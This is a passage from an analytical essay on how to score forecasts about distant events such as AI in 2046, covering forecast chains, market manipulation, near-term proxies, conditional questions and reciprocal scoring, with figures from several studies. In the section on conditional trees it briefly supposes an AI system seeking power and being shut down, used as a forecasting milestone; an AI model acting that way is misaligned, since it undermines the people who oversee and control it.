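|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 12% |

If this applied in full to the 2046 question, the first aggregates would contain little beyond what everyone had already read. But the formula assumes that nobody learns between rounds, whereas a platform would publish each aggregate and forecasters could learn from it. Allen and colleagues also model traders who see past prices. As long as random trading adds noise to those prices, the prices still give too much weight to public information and respond slowly to changes in the underlying value. A single AI model predicting its own later forecasts largely avoids the problem, provided the later copies know everything the earlier ones knew.

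In *Arbitrage Chains*, Dow and Gorton (1994) reach a similar conclusion about traders who must sell after a short time. A trader with good news about a distant event buys only if another informed trader is likely to push the price up before the first has to sell. Otherwise, the trader does not act on the news, and the price stays wrong until the event is close.

A chain is still fairer to well-informed people than a beauty contest, in which forecasters guess what others think today. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/1/21* (2021) gives the example of someone who overhears Vladimir Putin planning to start a nuclear war tomorrow. In a beauty contest they should keep quiet, since nobody else will forecast the war, but with yearly scoring they should speak up, because everyone will know about it by next year.

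A crowd's forecast can also stay wrong for a long time even when private clues play no part. On Foresight Exchange's question about the collapse of the US government, a forecaster scored against the following year's price would probably have done well by repeating the stale 20%.

In *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, Evans, Hommes and colleagues studied this kind of drift in a laboratory experiment with 240 participants. Groups of ten forecast the price of "chickens" that laid a fixed number of "eggs" each period, and a computer traded for them based on their forecasts. Each period carried a 5% risk that bird flu would kill all the chickens, which made a chicken worth 19 periods of eggs. Some participants forecast the next period's price, and others forecast the average price over the next ten periods.

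When everyone forecast one period ahead, they tended to follow recent trends. Prices strayed from the true value for long spells, and in some groups they rose to several times that value before crashing. Replacing 30% of the group with long-horizon forecasters significantly reduced the errors. Raising the share to 50% reduced them again, but raising it to 100% made no significant further difference. The long-horizon forecasters disagreed more with each other, which kept them from all following the same trend.

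The 2046 chain would be more stable in one respect, since everyone knows when it ends. But the chickens produced eggs every period, which regularly reminded people what the chickens were worth, while the 2046 question produces nothing until it resolves. In the experiments behind *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, prices settled near the true value when investors held shares to maturity and collected the dividends. When investors left the market earlier and received only the going price, prices lost their connection to the dividends. Forecasters in a chain are supposed to work backward from the final value, but these investors tended to project prices forward instead.

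### Moving next year's aggregate

A forecaster can also make a prediction come true by changing the number used to score it. A commenter on *Higher-Order Forecasts* warns that markets about other markets are generally easier to manipulate than markets about events, and that they could make the original market less reliable.

A forecaster could predict in 2026 that the market price on a question resolving in 2046 will be 70% a year later, even though their honest estimate is 50%, and then trade to make the prediction come true. If the market uses Hanson's market maker with the liquidity parameter b set to 1,000, they can push the price from 50 to 70 cents in 2027 by spending $511 on contracts worth $424 at their honest estimate, for an expected loss of $87. If the sponsor pays $10,000 times the improvement in squared error, the prediction earns $400, which more than covers that loss. With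 b = 10,000, the expected loss would be about $870, and the manipulation would not be worthwhile.

On an unpaid platform, someone who moves the aggregate loses only points. The median of 1,900 people is hard to shift, but the Metaculus questions about the US economy in 2035 had only six to eight forecasters each, so a few extra accounts would be enough to shift their medians. An organiser could make manipulation harder by averaging the aggregate over several dates chosen at random afterwards.

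### Tying the chain to the truth

Supporters' main answer to both fashion and manipulation is that the last forecast in the chain is scored against the actual outcome. Arun calls this final reward essential, since without it a model could give any forecast as long as its later forecasts agreed. The 2045 forecasters are paid for being right about the event, so the 2044 forecasters should try to predict an accurate forecast, and so on back to 2026. Ordinary prediction markets already pay out on the actual outcome, but nobody seems to have run a yearly chain to its end. Each group must also trust all the later ones, as well as the organiser's ability to keep paying for two decades.

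Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, propose a worldwide forecasting system for 2050 that would score people periodically and let them transfer their positions. They take the idea from futures exchanges, where traders settle gains and losses every day at market prices. They note, however, that a futures price has to match the market price of the goods when the contract expires, whereas noise and sentiment could dominate a forecast about 2050 for decades before it resolves. They report no trial of the system.

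A sponsor could instead score the crowd against a skilled reference group, such as superforecasters paid next year to study the question for a fixed number of hours. This would make next year's number much harder to manipulate and probably less influenced by fashion. Karger and colleagues expect the most useful people in tournaments on existential risk to be short-range updaters rather than long-view visionaries. This group would mostly have to update on a year's news, but it would still need some reason to be right about 2046. No organiser seems to have tried this over successive years. The nearest evidence is the chicken experiment, where a minority of long-horizon forecasters helped keep everyone else's prices closer to the true value.

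Random checks would make the chain cheaper. Arun suggests that a model might do almost as well if it believed it would receive rewards only some of the time. But a check in 2030 could still only compare one forecast with another. Mixing in outcomes from questions that have already resolved would tie the scores partly to real events, and AI researchers have tried this. *Advancing Event Forecasting* describes work by Halawi and colleagues in 2024 that counted an answer as correct if it lay between the market's forecast and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the market's forecast was 60% and the event happened, any answer from 60% to 75% counted as correct.

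Nobody seems to have published a simple test of this approach that anyone with access to past forecasts could run. The test would use questions that ran for several years and have since resolved. It would rank the early forecasters by how well they predicted the aggregate a year later, then check whether that ranking matched their accuracy on the outcome.

### Scoring forecasts on nearer events

Using a nearer event as a short-term proxy would tie early payments to facts instead of opinions. Tereick gives the example of whether AI will have superhuman abilities on a broad range of cognitive tasks in fifty years. In 2022, his proxy was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years. AI models reached gold-medal standard in 2025, so forecasters could have received their scores on that proxy decades before the main question resolves.

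Tereick judges a proxy by its sensitivity and specificity, as doctors judge a medical test. Sensitivity is the chance that the proxy happens if the distant event will happen, and specificity is the chance that the proxy doesn't happen if the distant event won't. A perfect proxy would have 100% for both, but it's easy to raise one by lowering the other. For example, "superhuman AI within five years" will never be a false positive for "superhuman AI within fifty years", but it will almost certainly resolve no, and we would learn very little from that.

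He would have domain experts write the proxies, because they can think of developments that wouldn't occur to anyone else, and have skilled forecasters supply the probabilities. Suppose forecasters give a proxy for the 2046 question a 40% chance. They put the 2046 event at 80% if the proxy happens and 30% if it doesn't. The overall probability is then

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%

The proxy's sensitivity is 0.32/0.5, or 64%, and its specificity is 0.42/0.5, or 84%. Tereick suggests measuring a proxy's value by how much it should improve later forecasts. Knowing this proxy's result would reduce the expected log score on the 2046 question from 0.69 to 0.57. A proxy that had a 1% chance of happening and guaranteed a yes in 2046 would reduce it by less than 0.01. The organiser can calculate the reduction as soon as the forecasts are in, and can then pay the expert who wrote the proxy question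 immediately. The organiser could instead pay experts for questions whose answers should reduce disagreement among forecasters.

The proxy resolves only the 40% forecast. The 80% and 30% forecasts are still about 2046, and Tereick would reward those by comparing them with other forecasters' answers.

People paid for predicting a proxy will study the proxy, whether or not that helps with the distant question. Tereick separates deep facts that affect both events, such as the physical limits on computing, from accidents that affect only one, such as office politics at a leading AI company. Suppose a forecaster learns that a company will put a large team on the proxy task, which raises the chance of the proxy event from 40% to 60% but doesn't affect the 2046 question. If the prize is $100 times one minus the Brier score, that discovery adds $4 to the forecaster's expected prize, four times as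 much as their research on the 2046 question adds, and the money arrives sooner.

It could also make the distant forecast worse. An organiser who kept the old 80% and 30% would now calculate 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, and raise the forecast for 2046 from 50% to 60% because of a staffing decision. Forecasters would have to lower the 80% to avoid this, since a success that came from extra staff is weaker evidence about AI in general. They have little reason to do so if most of their pay comes from the proxy.

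Using several proxies would reduce the effect of any one accident. *When Decay Meets Stakes* proposes an "evidence ladder" of public, scored forecasts on near-term proxies, linked into causal chains that lead to the distant outcome. It also recommends keeping long-term commitments reversible unless they pass these tests. But an early milestone's effect can weaken at each step of the chain. If a 2030 milestone raises the chance of a 2038 milestone by 50 percentage points, and the 2038 milestone raises the chance of the 2046 event by 50 points, the 2030 milestone raises the chance of the 2046 event by only 25 points, assuming it has no other influence. The proxies that resolve soonest, and so reward forecasters soonest, will usually have the weakest connection to the 2046 event.

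## The view that conditional questions can stand in for the distant one

A proxy can reward forecasters early, but someone still has to judge what its result means for 2046. Conditional questions ask forecasters to make that judgment in advance. They forecast whether a milestone will happen within a few years, then forecast the distant outcome twice, once assuming the milestone happens and once assuming it doesn't. The milestone forecast can be scored soon, and when the milestone resolves, everyone else knows from the conditional forecasts how far to change their minds about the distant outcome.

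### One milestone and two branches

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a particular kind of disaster by the end of 2046, and a 30% chance that AI will reach some worrying milestone by the end of 2030. A forecaster thinks that the milestone would raise the chance of disaster to 22%. That settles the other branch, because the two branches, weighted by how likely they are, have to average 10%:

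0.3 × 0.22 + 0.7 × x = 0.10

This gives x = 0.034/0.7, or about 4.9%. If 2030 ends without the milestone, the forecaster should be about half as worried as before.

People find it hard to keep their conditional and overall forecasts consistent. Someone who put the first branch at 50% would imply an overall chance of at least 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, which contradicts their overall forecast of 10%. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters in their study of AI risk often made this mistake at first, although most were superforecasters or experts. Their survey checked the answers and prompted people to revise them.

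The two branches also show disagreements that a single forecast hides. Two people can agree on the 10% and the 30% while one thinks the milestone would change the forecast a lot and the other would stay at 10% either way. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives this as a reason for asking such questions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a forecaster could also take someone else's breakdown of a problem, put their own probabilities into it and see what forecast results.

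### How much a milestone is worth

McCaslin and colleagues value a milestone much as Tereick values a proxy, by how much its result should improve the log score on the distant question. In the example, learning the milestone's result lowers the expected log score from 0.325 to 0.294. Knowing the answer to the distant question for certain would lower it to zero, so the milestone removes 0.031/0.325, or about 9.5%, of the uncertainty.

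The same calculation for two other milestones shows why drama is a poor guide:

| Chance of milestone | Disaster if it happens | Disaster if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.2% |

The second milestone would be very alarming, but it almost certainly won't happen, and we would learn very little from its absence. The third may well happen or not, but the result hardly matters.

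### Conditional trees for AI risk

McCaslin's group at the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether interviews could produce better milestones than forecasting platforms do. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The distant question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Interviewees named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their answer, usually at three successive dates. These events formed a "conditional tree", with a branch for each way the milestones could turn out. Staff turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

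Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used those answers, along with rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list for closer study, at about 20 minutes each. They later compared 13 interview questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions removed nine times as much uncertainty on average as the popular ones (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference between the two sets wasn't statistically significant.

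Even at nine times as much, the average interview question for 2030 removed only about 1.2% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The best one, on whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money, removed 3.55%, mostly because of one superforecaster. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which amounts to removing 25% of their uncertainty. For the other seven, the question removed an average of about 0.5% of the uncertainty. If that average replaced the 3.55%, the ratio would fall from nine to about six.

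The comparison also favored the interview questions, because the same superforecasters had helped pick them for being informative, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. Popularity seems to be a bad way to find milestones. The parity question drew 2,800 forecasters on Metaculus but removed only 0.14% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

The experts' answers are more troubling for anyone hoping to learn about the distant future soon. The eleven experts put the chance of extinction at 17% on average, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%, and each rated a few randomly chosen questions. Milestones for 2030 removed 0.63% of their uncertainty on average, while those for 2050 to 2070 removed 5.9%. The superforecasters saw no such gap. If the experts are right, the milestones most worth knowing about are themselves decades away. The parity question also removed far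 more uncertainty for the experts (4.19%) than for the superforecasters, though only four experts rated it.

Forecasters can learn more from several milestones together than from one. Seven of the superforecasters considered all sixteen combinations of outcomes for four milestones. Their average forecast would rise from 0.94% to 10% if all four happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. But two of the four don't resolve until 2050.

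A conditional forecast made in 2023 may be badly out of date by the time anyone needs it in 2030. The average forecast was 0.25% in the main survey in July 2023 and 0.94% in the follow-up in early 2024. Over that period, one superforecaster went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the milestones had resolved. On average, the group had expected only one of the 2030 milestones to have an effect as large as these fourfold increases.

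### The part that nobody can score yet

Metaculus introduced conditional pairs in February 2023. Each pair joins a "parent" question, the milestone, to a "child", the outcome. In the launch example, the community gave Alphabet's market value a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition is met. This keeps the scoring rule proper, since the other forecast can't affect the score.

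The system works well when both events are close. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) offered one new pair a week for 14 months, about 60 in total. For the disaster question, though, most of the wait remains:

| Forecast | If the milestone happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone by 2030: 30% | scored in 2030 | scored in 2030 |
| Disaster, given the milestone: 22% | scored in 2046 | never scored |
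| Disaster, given no milestone: 4.9% | never scored | scored in 2046 |

As with Tereick's proxies, only the milestone forecast gets an early score. Research on the two conditional forecasts also pays less than research on an ordinary distant question, because each forecast counts only if its condition is met. The 22% forecast has a 30% chance of counting. Research that would earn an extra dollar in 2046 on an ordinary question therefore has an expected reward of 30 cents if it improves that forecast instead, worth about 14 cents today at a 4% discount rate.

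A good record on milestones also doesn't show that a forecaster understands what those milestones imply about the distant outcome. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate or how best to ask for them. They suggest returning to participants from 2030 onwards, as the milestones resolve, to see whether they update their forecasts as they had expected to. An organiser could score the 22% in 2030 against the crowd's new forecast, but this interim scoring would carry the same risk of rewarding fashionable views.

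Participation has been low on platforms that reward forecasters with points or play money. McCaslin and colleagues put their main question, four of the milestones and four conditional pairs on Metaculus in August 2024. The main question, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024), had 76 forecasters in October 2025. Participation was a little higher, at 142 forecasters, on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), which counts its deadline from a milestone.

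The voting-and-travel milestone on Manifold, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, attracted five traders. The conditional forecasts, in *Conditional on the following events*, had two traders and Ṁ230 of trading in May 2026, and their prices were barely consistent. In one pair, the chance of extinction was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubled every two years and 5% if it didn't, so the overall chance could be at most 13%. In another, it was 45% if developers shut down an AI system for seeking power and 13% if they didn't, so the overall chance had to be at least 13%. Both pairs can be right only if revenue is certain to double every two years and the shutdown is certain not to happen.

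### Paid surveys in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have had much more success when they pay people for their time. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used AI progress by 2030 as the milestone and the US economy in 2050 as one of the distant outcomes. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

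The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s overall, and 3.5% if progress was rapid. In the rapid case, they expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The experts received $100 an hour for five to ten hours, with $500 prizes for the best written reasoning. None of the money depended on accuracy, so the 2050 date didn't discourage experts from taking part, but they had no financial incentive to forecast accurately.

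The survey also found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was about how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than how fast AI would improve. If that is correct, resolving the milestone question in 2030 will leave most of the disagreement about 2050 unsettled, because nobody can score the conditional forecasts, where the experts disagree most, until 2050.

Milestones can still expose mistakes quickly. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed over 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until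 after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

Nobody seems to have published a follow-up showing whether the same experts' estimates then rose fivefold. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* It asked 77 superforecasters and experts about a very similar risk after o3's result. Their median was also 0.3%, though they were a different group and the question was broader, counting outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage as well. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about treating the 1.5% as a prediction of what forecasters will believe once the milestone arrives.

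Parry's group questioned its forecasters again after one milestone, a trial with 153 novices. In the trial, 5.2% of those with access to AI models completed three key laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also forecast the risk if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and the median rose to 0.7%. If a trial produces that result, the researchers can check whether the forecasters update that far, years before anyone could check a forecast about 2046.

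### Bets that end in a refund

Conditional markets usually cancel the bets and return the money if the condition isn't met. Suppose a contract on the disaster, given the milestone, costs 22 cents, and a trader thinks it should cost 32. The trader expects to make 10 cents if the milestone happens, but there is a 70% chance that it won't, so the expected profit is only 3 cents. If it doesn't happen, the trader gets the 22 cents back after four years and has lost almost 4 cents of interest at 4%. Refunds are more likely when the milestone is less likely, so markets are least attractive for the surprising events that people would most like to understand.

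*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), a post on Manifold, proposes replacing refunded bets with a single market on every combination of condition and outcome. In the example, a contract that pays $1 if the milestone and the disaster both happen would cost 0.3 × 22, or 6.6 cents. The other 15.4 cents of the 22-cent refundable bet pay only for the refund. A trader who agrees that the milestone has a 30% chance would value the 6.6-cent contract at 9.6 cents, and so would expect the same 3-cent profit while locking up less than a third as much money.

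The saving adds a risk, because the trader now loses everything if the milestone doesn't happen, even if they are right about how the two events are connected. A 45% expected return by 2046 is still less than 2% a year, so the platform would need to pay interest as well.

### Why a conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker

A conditional forecast estimates what we should expect after learning that something has happened, not what would follow from making it happen. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this distinction with mask mandates. An adviser might ask how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't, then treat the difference as the effect of the mandate. But governments are more likely to require masks when the disease is spreading badly.

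Suppose a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely, and that the mandate would save lives in both:

| | Chance of a mandate | Deaths with it | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe wave | 80% | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Mild wave | 20% | 150,000 | 200,000 |

A mandate is a sign that the wave is probably severe, so an honest forecaster expects 350,000 deaths if there is one (0.8 × 400,000 + 0.2 × 150,000). Without a mandate the wave is probably mild, and the same kind of calculation gives 260,000, so the adviser would conclude that masks cause 90,000 deaths.

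The same thing happens with AI. In McCaslin's study, the superforecasters expected to be 2.4 times as worried about extinction, on average, if developers had to shut down an expensive AI system because it was seeking power. They surely didn't mean that leaving it running would be safer. They also expected to be slightly less worried if nobody had built an aligned AGI by 2070, probably because that would make it more likely that nobody had built any AGI. McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask for causes, and someone who wants warning signs doesn't need them. But the lack of causal information is a serious problem for a government deciding whether to restrict computing power, since governments may be most likely to do so once AI has become frightening.

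The objection matters most for futarchy, Hanson's proposal that governments choose policies by comparing conditional markets. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such markets don't reveal causes, and that the available fixes are painful. Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, points to prices that are conditional on random decisions. If a coin toss decided whether to impose the mandate, the mandate would not be evidence about the wave, and the forecast would correctly be lower with a mandate (275,000 deaths) than without one (350,000). But few governments would toss a coin over masks. If they did so for one decision in a hundred and only those bets counted, traders would get refunds on the other ninety-nine. The method also can't be used for conditions such as an AI system reaching a milestone, which nobody can decide by coin toss.

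Karger and colleagues prefer to change the question, asking for one forecast of the outcome as things stand and another that assumes the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged for the moment. Forecasters then only have to consider what the policy would do, not what would lead a government to act. The first forecast may include some chance that the government adopts the policy later, so they suggest that organisers could add a third that assumes the government doesn't adopt it immediately. The timing matters because if the policy started in a year's time, forecasters would have to imagine everything that might happen in that year and how well the policy would work in each case.

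Williams and colleagues asked about safeguards in much this way. They told experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The experts' median estimate of the epidemic risk was then 1.25%. With protections against misuse of AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

This makes the forecasts more useful for choosing a policy, but even harder to score. If the government doesn't act immediately, nobody will ever see the outcome that forecasters were asked to assume. Karger and colleagues therefore reward forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

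## The view that forecasters can be scored against each other

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which lets an organiser pay forecasters within weeks, even if the question resolves in 2046 or never. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has used it for long-run questions. The method could be worth using even if it isn't as good as scoring against the outcome. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues argue that even modest gains in information, useful only for plans covering the next one to five years, could save a huge number of lives in expectation.

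### Two groups that predict each other

For the 2046 question, an organiser would recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. The forecasters would discuss the question within their own group, then each enter a forecast. The organiser would work out each group's median and pay everyone according to how close their forecast was to the other group's median.

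Suppose each person earns $200 minus $10,000 times the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median. If group B's median is 58%, someone in group A who said 60% earns $196, and someone who copied the public forecast of 50% earns $136.

The method assumes that forecasters can usually best predict what careful strangers will conclude by thinking carefully about the question themselves. But the payment depends only on the other group's forecasts, so the method works only if forecasters expect each other to be careful.

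### When everyone gives the easy answer

Karger and colleagues use a small game to show what can go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. If all three give the same answer, each wins a large prize. Otherwise, nobody wins anything.

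Each of the three answers is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone gives it, nobody can do better by changing only their own answer. If Bob and Charlie say zero, Anna loses the prize by saying anything else, however good her model is. The organiser can't rule out the lazy answer either, because they are still trying to find out the right one.

Now suppose Anna always does the serious modeling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone does, though not necessarily who. Suppose also that they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, and that the prize is worth the effort. Any answer except 500 million is then certain to lose, so the only remaining equilibrium is for everyone to do the work. The argument still holds with a million players.

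That argument relies on a prize that requires everyone to agree. The version Karger and colleagues recommend uses the other group's median, which one person can hardly move. If Anna were the only diligent member of two groups of twelve, both medians would still be zero, and zero would still be the most profitable answer. The same argument would rule out the lazy equilibrium only if forecasters expected at least half of the other group to work hard. Choosing people with strong records makes that more believable, but an open platform couldn't guarantee it.

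### What a bigger prize buys

Karger and colleagues also model how much work people will do. A forecaster who puts in effort e gets an estimate that is correct on average, with a variance of 1/e. If θ is the truth, f the forecast and f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts, the forecaster's payoff is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, π is the size of the prize for being close to the others, and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The best forecast is a weighted average:

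f = (α × own estimate of θ + π × expected average forecast) / (α + π)

The formula in the paper leaves out the division by α + π. If α is 1, π is 3 and both quantities being averaged are 60%, the printed version gives a forecast of 240%. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusions, since the result is described and treated as a weighted average in the text.

If everyone else reports their own estimate, the average of a large crowd will be close to θ. A forecaster's best guess of that average is then also their best guess of the truth, so they should report it honestly. Their expected loss from error is (α + π)/e, where e is their effort. If each unit of effort adds c to their loss, the best amount of effort is √((α + π)/c), and a sponsor who raises α + π from 1 to 4 doubles it. Without the prize, the sponsor can rely only on the forecasters' own interest in the truth.

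In the model, however, forecasters begin with no shared opinion, so every value of θ seems equally likely to them. People who forecast AI in 2046 have mostly read the same papers and seen the same public forecasts. Suppose an honest estimate would give half its weight to this shared evidence and half to the forecaster's own research. With α at 1 and π at 3, adding the shared evidence to the model cuts the weight on private research from 50% to 20%. If forecasters care only about the prize, that weight falls to zero and they all report the estimate that the shared evidence supports.

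Allen and colleagues found the same pull in financial markets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check. It illustrates the pull with a game in which two strangers win by giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

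### Private knowledge, expected bias and cheating

Karger and colleagues illustrate private knowledge with a forecaster who has read an important article in an uncommon language. If nobody in the other group will see the article, the forecaster should ignore it. Their answer is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

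This works for information that a diligent stranger might find. Suppose the article moves the forecaster's belief from 50% to 60%, and the other team's median will be 60% if anyone on the team finds it and 50% if nobody does. If each person has a 10% chance of finding it, the best forecast is 59.9%, almost exactly what the forecaster believes. But if the information came from a conversation inside an AI company, each person's chance of learning it might be 0.1%. The other team would then miss it 95% of the time, and the best forecast would be 50.5%. Even if someone did learn it, they would have to persuade much of the team to move the median.

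A forecaster may also expect the other group to be biased. Someone who thinks the others underestimate the risk of a pandemic, for example, earns more by understating it too. Karger and colleagues reply that this stops being profitable when the others have good records, and point out that superforecasters were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. But those questions resolved quickly, and nobody has a record on AI in 2046 that could reassure a forecaster who thinks the other group is wrong.

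Karger and colleagues suggest discouraging laziness by requiring everyone to contribute visibly to their team's discussion and by having outside judges award prizes for the best written reasoning. These measures reward work directly, so they could help under any scoring system.

Cheating is harder to prevent than in ordinary tournaments, where forecasts are scored against the outcome. Two friends on different teams could agree on a number and skip the research. Using the median limits how much they can change the target, but one could still tell the other their team's median if the platform displays it to members. Karger and colleagues recommend keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring the discussions and using more than two teams, so that a cheater doesn't know whose forecasts will count.

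### Testing it on 1,284 people

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring in a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and asked them ten questions about June 30, less than four weeks away. The questions covered COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, the oil price, the US stock market, the temperature in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

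The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed, or gave logically impossible answers, which left 1,284 participants in three groups. They told the Brier group that the five people closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each. The reciprocal group had the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people chosen at random won $100. The researchers also asked 17 superforecasters the same questions and scored them against the outcomes.

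The main measure of error was the squared distance between the 50th percentile and the outcome. The researchers rescaled it so that the control group's average was zero and lower numbers were better. A secondary measure used all five percentiles.

| Group | People | Median error, main measure | Median error, all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
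| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The Brier and reciprocal groups performed almost identically on the main measure (p = 0.40), and both did clearly better than the control group. The two groups also spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. This is encouraging because people trying to match a panel did about as well at forecasting as people trying to match reality.

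The methods may not be equally good, even though the difference between them wasn't significant. The groups' mean (not median) errors were −0.18 for Brier scoring and −0.12 for reciprocal scoring, with a margin of error of about 0.13 on the gap. Reciprocal scoring could therefore have matched Brier scoring or lost most of the improvement that Brier scoring brought.

Brier scoring did significantly better on the secondary measure (p = 0.03), but that measure adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, so a forecaster does best by putting all five at their best guess instead of giving an honest range. The Brier group's typical range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, which may explain part of its advantage.

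A bigger limitation, as Lehmann points out, is that the participants were amateurs predicting experts, rather than two similar groups predicting each other. They could reasonably assume that the experts would be closer to the truth. The experts also had a prize for predicting the outcome, so the rewards depended partly on what actually happened. If two ordinary groups predicted each other on a question about 2046, neither group's rewards would depend on the outcome. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters might respond differently and be better at colluding. The experiment shows that people will work to predict a panel they trust when the subject is next month's weather or oil price, but it is far from showing that two groups would make good forecasts about events decades away.

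### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

The second study by Karger and colleagues used two real teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They then forecast deaths in 2020 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies, and deaths in 2021 under some of them, assuming the government introduced the policies immediately. For the first four days they worked alone, without seeing the message boards or other people's forecasts. Part of their pay depended on the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's medians.

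The teams ranked the policies in very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Both thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives in 2020, more than 40,000 on the combined forecast. A $20 billion vaccine prize came last. Later research broadly supported their view that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings had limited value, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy.

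The forecasts that assumed no new policy can be checked, unlike those for policies that the government didn't adopt. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and the country had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The forecasters may still have been right about which policies were best. But they earned their bonus for matching the other team, so someone who correctly predicted 379,000 would have lost money by submitting that forecast.

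The teams couldn't talk to each other, but both drew on published models, medical papers and the news. If those sources were too optimistic in August 2020, separating the teams wouldn't have removed the error. Two groups forecasting the state of AI in 2046 would have the same problem, and they couldn't check their forecasts against an actual total a few months later.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, differing from their beliefs by 15% on average. So most of the group were honest even though their pay depended on others' opinions. That fits the effort model if they cared about the truth for its own sake, which would make α large. A prize can't make people care in this way, but an organiser can select forecasters who already do.

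### Using the crowd as a stand-in for the truth

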